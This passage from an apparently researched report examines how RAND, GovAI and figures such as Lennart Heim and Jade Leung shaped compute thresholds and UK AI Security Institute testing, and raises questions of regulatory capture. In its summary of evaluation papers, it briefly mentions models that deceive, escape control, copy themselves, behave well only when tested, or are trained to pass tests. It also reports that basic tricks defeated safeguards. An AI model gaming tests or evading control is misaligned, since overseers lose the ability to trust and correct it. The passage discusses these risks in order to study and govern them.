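| RAND staff supplied substantial drafts of section 4 | Politico's reporting | Second-hand; Cruz produced no drafts |
| The order contains all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony | Citations to the testimony and the order | Cruz did not list the six or match them to provisions |
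| Matheny is a trustee of Anthropic | A company announcement from September 2023 | Out of date by the time of the letter |
| Open Philanthropy is the "charitable arm" of AI companies | A Politico article on lobbying | Wrong; its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna |
| RAND supported government censorship | A RAND report and two Homeland Security research contracts | The contracts show that RAND studied misinformation for the government; they do not show that it censored anyone |

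Even a perfect match between the testimony and the order would not show which influenced the other. Alstott testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. If Politico was right about the drafts, RAND may already have been working on the text by then. The order may have adopted Alstott's ideas, or he may have recommended to the Senate what he expected the order to contain. The testimony and the order may also both have drawn on proposals common at the time.

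Matheny's role at Anthropic is more awkward for RAND. In September 2023 he became one of five members of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of its directors. He left that December, and Anthropic said he wanted to pre-empt possible conflicts of interest over policy. He was therefore a trustee of a frontier lab when Biden signed an order that regulated frontier labs and that his own staff had contributed to. Hiday said that RAND had reviewed the position for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". That addresses the concern about personal profit, but not the conflict between advising the government on a company's regulation and helping to oversee that company. Matheny's reason for leaving suggests that he saw this problem.

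In describing one gift to RAND, Open Philanthropy staff wrote that Matheny's earlier work had impressed them. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the gift, was on Anthropic's board in October 2023. The foundation said he had no financial interest in the company.

### Heim's argument for governing chips

Heim joined GovAI's winter fellowship with little experience in the field, then became a Research Scholar and later a staff researcher. GovAI listed him under "Notable Departures" in its 2023 report and called him "an advertisement for our talent development efforts". He left to lead a technical governance team at RAND, probably in early 2024, and remained affiliated with GovAI as an adjunct fellow. GovAI's *Lennart Heim* lists him as an associate information scientist at RAND and a professor at its graduate school, and Just Security's *Lennart Heim* adds that he leads compute research at the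 centre Alstott directed. Neither profile is dated, so it is unclear whether he still held these posts in late 2026.

His fullest statement of the case for compute governance is a long paper with 18 co-authors, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. It starts from Buchanan's triad. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to recall once someone has published them. Chips are physical objects, and four features make them easier to govern:

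- They are detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before networking, storage and cooling.
- They are excludable. Whoever holds the chips can refuse to let others use them, and a cloud company can cut off a customer.
- They are quantifiable. A regulator can count chips and knows how many operations each can perform per second.
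- Few firms make them. A handful of companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the machines that print the finest circuits.

Governments could use these features to see who is building advanced AI, direct computing power towards useful projects, or enforce rules by limiting access. The 19 co-authors disagreed about which of these uses would be desirable. Five of them listed OpenAI as an employer or affiliation, so people with ties to a company that such policies would regulate helped make the case for them.

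The same paper covers the main objections. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its customers are computing, and closer monitoring would threaten privacy and trade secrets. Some dangerous military or biological models might need little computing power. Control over chips could also concentrate power in a few governments and companies. Sastry and colleagues therefore proposed exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the controls regularly.

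The hardest problem is that better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with fewer chips. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim discussed this problem with an interviewer. He thought that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were then ordering over 1,000 chips for months at a time, few enough for a regulator to follow. He expected that number to grow as training became cheaper. He presented compute governance as a way to gain time to build other defences.

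### What 10^26 operations means

The AI Executive Order applied this idea by requiring reports on any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, which are simple calculations such as a multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the figures for an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second:

1. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 at full speed performs 312 × 10^12 × 604,800, or about 1.9 × 10^20, operations a week.
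2. Dividing 10^26 by that number gives about 530,000 chip-weeks.
3. A developer would therefore need about 53,000 A100s running for ten weeks.

In practice, chips run well below their maximum speed. At 40% of that speed, the same job would take about 132,000 A100s, though a developer using newer chips would need fewer. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

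The order's separate threshold for computing clusters was 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 320,000 A100s at full speed. A cluster of that size could reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. A company could also train a reportable model on a much smaller cluster by taking longer, so the order needed both tests.

Heim and Koessler defended such thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, an outsider such as a cloud company can check it, and small developers fall below the threshold. But they warned that the number of operations is only a rough guide to risk. They said regulators should use it to decide which models to examine, then rely on tests of each model to decide what safeguards it needs. The AI researcher Sara Hooker had argued that computing power was a poor proxy for risk and that any fixed threshold could soon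 be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the thresholds' purpose, since most rules in force used them only to trigger scrutiny.

Their own figures give her second point some support. The computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold in around 20 months. Improvements made after the main training run could also raise performance as much as five to 20 times more computing power would, often at about 1% of the original cost. A model trained with a tenth of the threshold could then perform as well as an unimproved model that crossed it.

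### How much policy can be traced to Heim

GovAI claimed that Heim's work had "shaped AI policy in both the US and UK", but named no specific decision. The reporting threshold is the most obvious candidate. Heim and Koessler list four earlier papers that suggested thresholds of this kind, two of them from 2023, the year of the order. Heim co-wrote one of those two with Janet Egan. GovAI's Markus Anderljung led the other, *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Heim did not co-write. The idea clearly circulated among his colleagues, but none of this shows who chose 10^26 or why. Heim's longer papers on the subject appeared after Biden signed the order.

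Heim and Egan proposed in a paper that cloud companies should verify the identity of customers who buy large amounts of computing power. GovAI later wrote that the US government was exploring such measures, and linked to an executive order from January 2021. That order came more than two years before the paper, so Heim and Egan did not originate the policy. They may have influenced its extension in the 2023 order, which asked for reports when foreign customers trained large models.

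He also advised the Commerce Department on how Chinese firms could reach controlled chips through cloud services. In Britain, he and his colleagues submitted evidence to the government's Future of Compute Review, but then complained that the finished review had ignored the question of responsible use.

Heim's clearest formal link to a regulator is a study he co-wrote for the European Commission's research service. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examined the thresholds in the EU AI Act. The Act already presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so the study could inform later changes but could not have been the source of that number. The Commission stated that the study did not necessarily reflect its position.

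RAND published Heim's commentary on the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, after the government had published the rule. He asked whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. The rule also used the 10^26 figure, this time to decide which model weights needed protection, and Heim described its purpose as keeping America and its allies ahead. His *Chinese AI Will Match America's* developed the point. It predicted that Chinese models would soon equal American ones but argued that the United States would keep an advantage because it owned far more chips, and better ones. The government withdrew the rule four months after publishing it.

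Trump revoked the AI Executive Order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A 2026 order on frontier models sets some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but its oversight is voluntary and it requires no licence. Of the policies discussed here, the chip controls on China have lasted longest, and Heim was still new to the field when they began. His record firmly meets the second of the four levels of evidence, because he worked on particular policies and advised governments on them. Meeting the third would require a draft or an official's account that traces a decision to his work.

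## Jade Leung: from GovAI to OpenAI to the British government

Jade Leung helped found GovAI, led OpenAI's governance team and then joined the British government, where she ran UK AISI's technical work. The institute tests models from several frontier labs, including OpenAI. Because Leung became an official, while Heim mostly advised officials from outside, there is more evidence for judging what Leung changed.

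### From Oxford to Downing Street

Leung trained as a civil engineer in Auckland and went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship. She completed a doctorate in international relations in 2019. Her thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, drew lessons from the politics of earlier technologies, according to MDWiki's *Jade Leung (engineer)*. She began working at GovAI before finishing the doctorate, as a project manager in 2018 and then as head of research and partnerships.

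Leung worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, at first as an adviser on governance and policy, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). BusinessCloud reports that she was promoted to governance lead in June 2022. In that post she led the company's work on safety standards, international cooperation and the regulation of the most advanced systems, according to The AI Summit London's *Jade Leung*.

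Leung moved to the British government in October 2023 and took a big pay cut, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. TIME and BusinessCloud both wrote that she joined as chief technology officer, but the AI Security Institute announced that appointment only in May 2024, in its *Fourth progress report* (2024), which dates her arrival to October. She probably held a different post in between.

In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She reported to Keir Starmer and the technology secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and UK AISI, according to Civil Service World's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Her role as adviser covered much more than testing, including using AI for economic growth.

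She no longer holds either post. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September that she would step back from both at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Some profiles, including GovAI's *Jade Leung*, still list her old jobs.

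### Two papers that called for tests

In February 2023, while at OpenAI, Leung helped organise a one-day workshop on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. One of the other two organisers was Anne le Roux, who left GovAI for Anthropic early that year. Leung then co-wrote two papers that presented such tests as central to regulating AI.

The earlier paper came out in May. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, wanted developers to find out whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it had a tendency to do so. By extreme they meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine capabilities to look for:

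- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating people
- political strategy
- acquiring or building weapons
- planning over long periods
- developing other AI systems
- knowing whether it is being trained, tested or used
- escaping its developer's control and running copies of itself

They proposed that a developer assume someone will misuse the model, or that the model itself will pursue harmful goals, and then ask whether its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm. If so, the developer should treat the model as highly dangerous and release it only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it would behave as intended. Test results would also help the developer decide whether to continue training, what to tell outsiders and how to secure the model. They also advised governments to track dangerous capabilities, invest in outside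 testing and require external audits of highly capable models.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that testing has weaknesses. Testers cannot foresee every route to harm, and they may miss a capability that a better prompt would reveal. A model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Developers could also train a model to pass the tests, as Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions tests.

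In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out how governments could give such tests legal force. It proposed a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and a way to enforce compliance. A supervisory authority could penalise developers that did not comply, or governments could require a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. The standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, scrutiny by outside experts and further checks after release.

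Developers would match their precautions to the risk they found. A chatbot that could answer elementary school biology questions would need no extra restrictions, but a developer should not deploy an assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023 but might become justified as models grew more dangerous.

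Staff of the companies that would face these rules helped write both papers. The May paper had 21 authors, of whom ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The July paper had 24, of whom eight listed an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations, including four who listed OpenAI. Most of the rest came from universities and research centres, including GovAI. Leung and Anderljung were among seven people who worked on both.

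The author lists do not reliably show who agreed with what. *Frontier AI Regulation* states that authorship does not imply support for all its claims, and Sara Hooker, who co-wrote it, later criticised computing thresholds.

### What UK AISI built

Before Leung arrived, the British government had already decided to test AI models. UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose chair, Ian Hogarth, started in June 2023. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), published that September, described the taskforce's mission as building a team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". By then, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the taskforce access to their models. It had also signed up ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and planned to work with Jeff Alstott's team at RAND.

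At the Bletchley Park summit that November, leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. In February, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that testing before release had begun. The institute's programme resembled what the two papers described in most respects, but it had no legal force.

| Proposal in the 2023 papers | What UK AISI did |
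|---|---|
| Test for hacking and weapons skills | Built tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities |
| Test for self-copying, deception and AI development | Included all three in its plans for testing autonomous systems |
| Test for persuasion and manipulation | Studied effects on individuals and society, and later published research on AI persuasion in *Science* |
| Test whether safeguards withstand misuse | Found in April 2024 that even basic tricks could defeat them |
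| Let outsiders test models before release | Tested unreleased models by agreement with companies |
| Require audits or licences by law | Advised governments, but did not certify or license models |

*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024. The institute used automated sets of hundreds of questions to get a quick estimate of a model's abilities. Specialists in a particular threat then probed the model in realistic scenarios. In human uplift studies, people such as novices or computer science students attempted a potentially harmful task with help from AI, and researchers measured whether the help made them better at it. These studies resemble randomised trials and come closer than a question set to measuring what a malicious user would gain.

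Leung and Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, stressed that the results were not "government safety certificates". They also reported that ministers planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would give it more power and independence. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute still described itself on its website as a directorate of the technology department.

The papers match the programme, which suggests influence, especially since a co-author of both papers led the technical work. The Cabinet Office credits Leung with "a leading role in establishing the AI Security Institute" and with helping to build its technical capability and programme. This is stronger evidence than anyone has offered for Heim, but it comes from a farewell announcement that doesn't link any particular test or decision to her.

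The match has other possible explanations. OpenAI and ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for several of these dangers before either paper appeared. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the May paper with Leung, joined the Taskforce's advisory board before she arrived, and Divya Siddarth, who co-wrote both papers, was already due to come on secondment. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also sat on the board, and with her advice the Taskforce would probably have tested for hacking skills whatever the papers had recommended.

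Leung therefore easily meets the second level of evidence, work on a particular policy, and comes close to the third. The case is stronger for the wider group than for her alone, because several of its members were advising the government when it made its early choices.

### How UK AISI hired

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the technology department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. The progress reports show how quickly that changed, though they do not all use the same measure.

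| Date | Technical researchers | Combined frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | No figure | Over 50 years |
| October 2023 | Team tripled | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | No figure |

Hogarth called years of experience the institute's core performance measure. This measure made sense for a government with almost no such experience, but it also rewarded the institute for hiring from the companies it would test. The September team included people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, and academic and non-profit research groups. In early 2024, Hogarth wanted the institute to have 50 to 60 researchers by the end of the year.

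Besides lending staff, GovAI wrote memos for officials, and its researchers spoke at the summit. In 2024, GovAI and UK AISI worked together on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. In one example, a developer argues that its model is too weak at hacking to add much risk.

Geoffrey Irving, the best-known recruit from a lab, had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became a research director at UK AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gave two main reasons. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought he could do more good in government, because very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. All but one of the many people he consulted agreed.

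Irving had a more personal reason too. Safety research at a lab can also speed up AI development, and although he often accepted the arguments for doing it anyway, he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He wrote that most people at the labs meant well, but that market forces constantly pushed them to put speed ahead of caution.

### Moves towards the labs

Allan Dafoe had moved from GovAI to Google DeepMind by May 2023, when he co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* with Ben Garfinkel of GovAI. He is now DeepMind's senior director of frontier strategy and governance, according to GovAI's *Team*, and remains a GovAI affiliate. Emma Bluemke, who had managed GovAI's research and helped develop its fellowships, later followed le Roux to Anthropic.

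None of the three was a regulator, so their moves carry less risk than moves by officials who have tested a company's models. The concern is that labs benefit from GovAI's reputation for independence while its researchers are thinking about their next job. But someone like Dafoe can push for safety policies from inside a company, where outside researchers have little power. It is hard to judge from his job title how far he has succeeded.

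Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024 after working on creating UK AISI, the Bletchley summit and a national computing resource for AI research. Hogarth said he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Rajkumar said he would continue to work on AI but did not name an employer. Given his knowledge of government testing, a job at a frontier lab would be far more sensitive than one at a university.

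### Shared staff and shared outlook

A tester who used to work at a lab may still have friends there or hope to return. A tester with neither tie may still have absorbed the lab's view of which risks matter and which remedies are realistic. Critics in Washington had made a related complaint about Horizon's fellows in 2023, but the experts in Britain were directly testing the companies' products.

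In a paper co-written with Leung, Anderljung and colleagues warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Regulators need knowledge of frontier AI, much of which is held by private companies, so rules that depend on it may favour those companies. The paper could also be an example of the problem, since a third of its authors had company affiliations.

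Irving later gave some evidence that working at a lab can narrow a researcher's outlook. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave the institute in 2026, he admitted that he had once thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He called this "a bad take" and blamed it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He wrote that safety teams at the companies tended to choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink. His change of mind also suggests that researchers can broaden their outlook after they leave a lab.

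The institute's dependence on the companies may be a bigger problem than its staff's careers. A tester who relies on a lab's goodwill for early access has a reason to avoid offending it, whether or not they ever worked there. UK AISI also withholds some results because they contain sensitive material, so outsiders cannot fully check whether it has been lenient. Its public finding that safeguards failed against basic attacks reflected badly on the industry, but one finding is not enough to show whether the institute has been lenient overall. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

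The main answer to these objections is that a government without experts would be even more dependent on the companies. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in May 2023 of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". The Taskforce quoted him in its first report and argued that without a neutral tester, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Anderljung and colleagues made the same point about capture, arguing that an official who knows much less than the company has to take its word. Leung told TIME that decisions about AI should rest with "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people", outside the organisations that build the models.

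In Irving's first days at the institute, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the commitments that 16 AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Officials without his background would have found it much harder to spot a promise that sounded strict but required little.

This makes a good case for hiring from the labs, provided the government also manages conflicts of interest. In its first report, the Taskforce said that all appointments would follow the technology department's normal policy on such conflicts, and that the standard business appointment rules would apply when people left. Under those rules, the government can delay a former official's new job or attach conditions to it, such as a ban on lobbying.

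Such rules deal with outside interests and future employers but do little about a shared outlook. To address that, Anderljung and colleagues suggested involving a wide range of interest groups, drawing on independent experts and rotating staff between roles. They also suggested mandatory cooling-off periods before former regulators work for companies they had regulated. A long cooling-off period would make returning to a lab less tempting, but it could also put off the researchers the institute most needs, who already take a pay cut to join.
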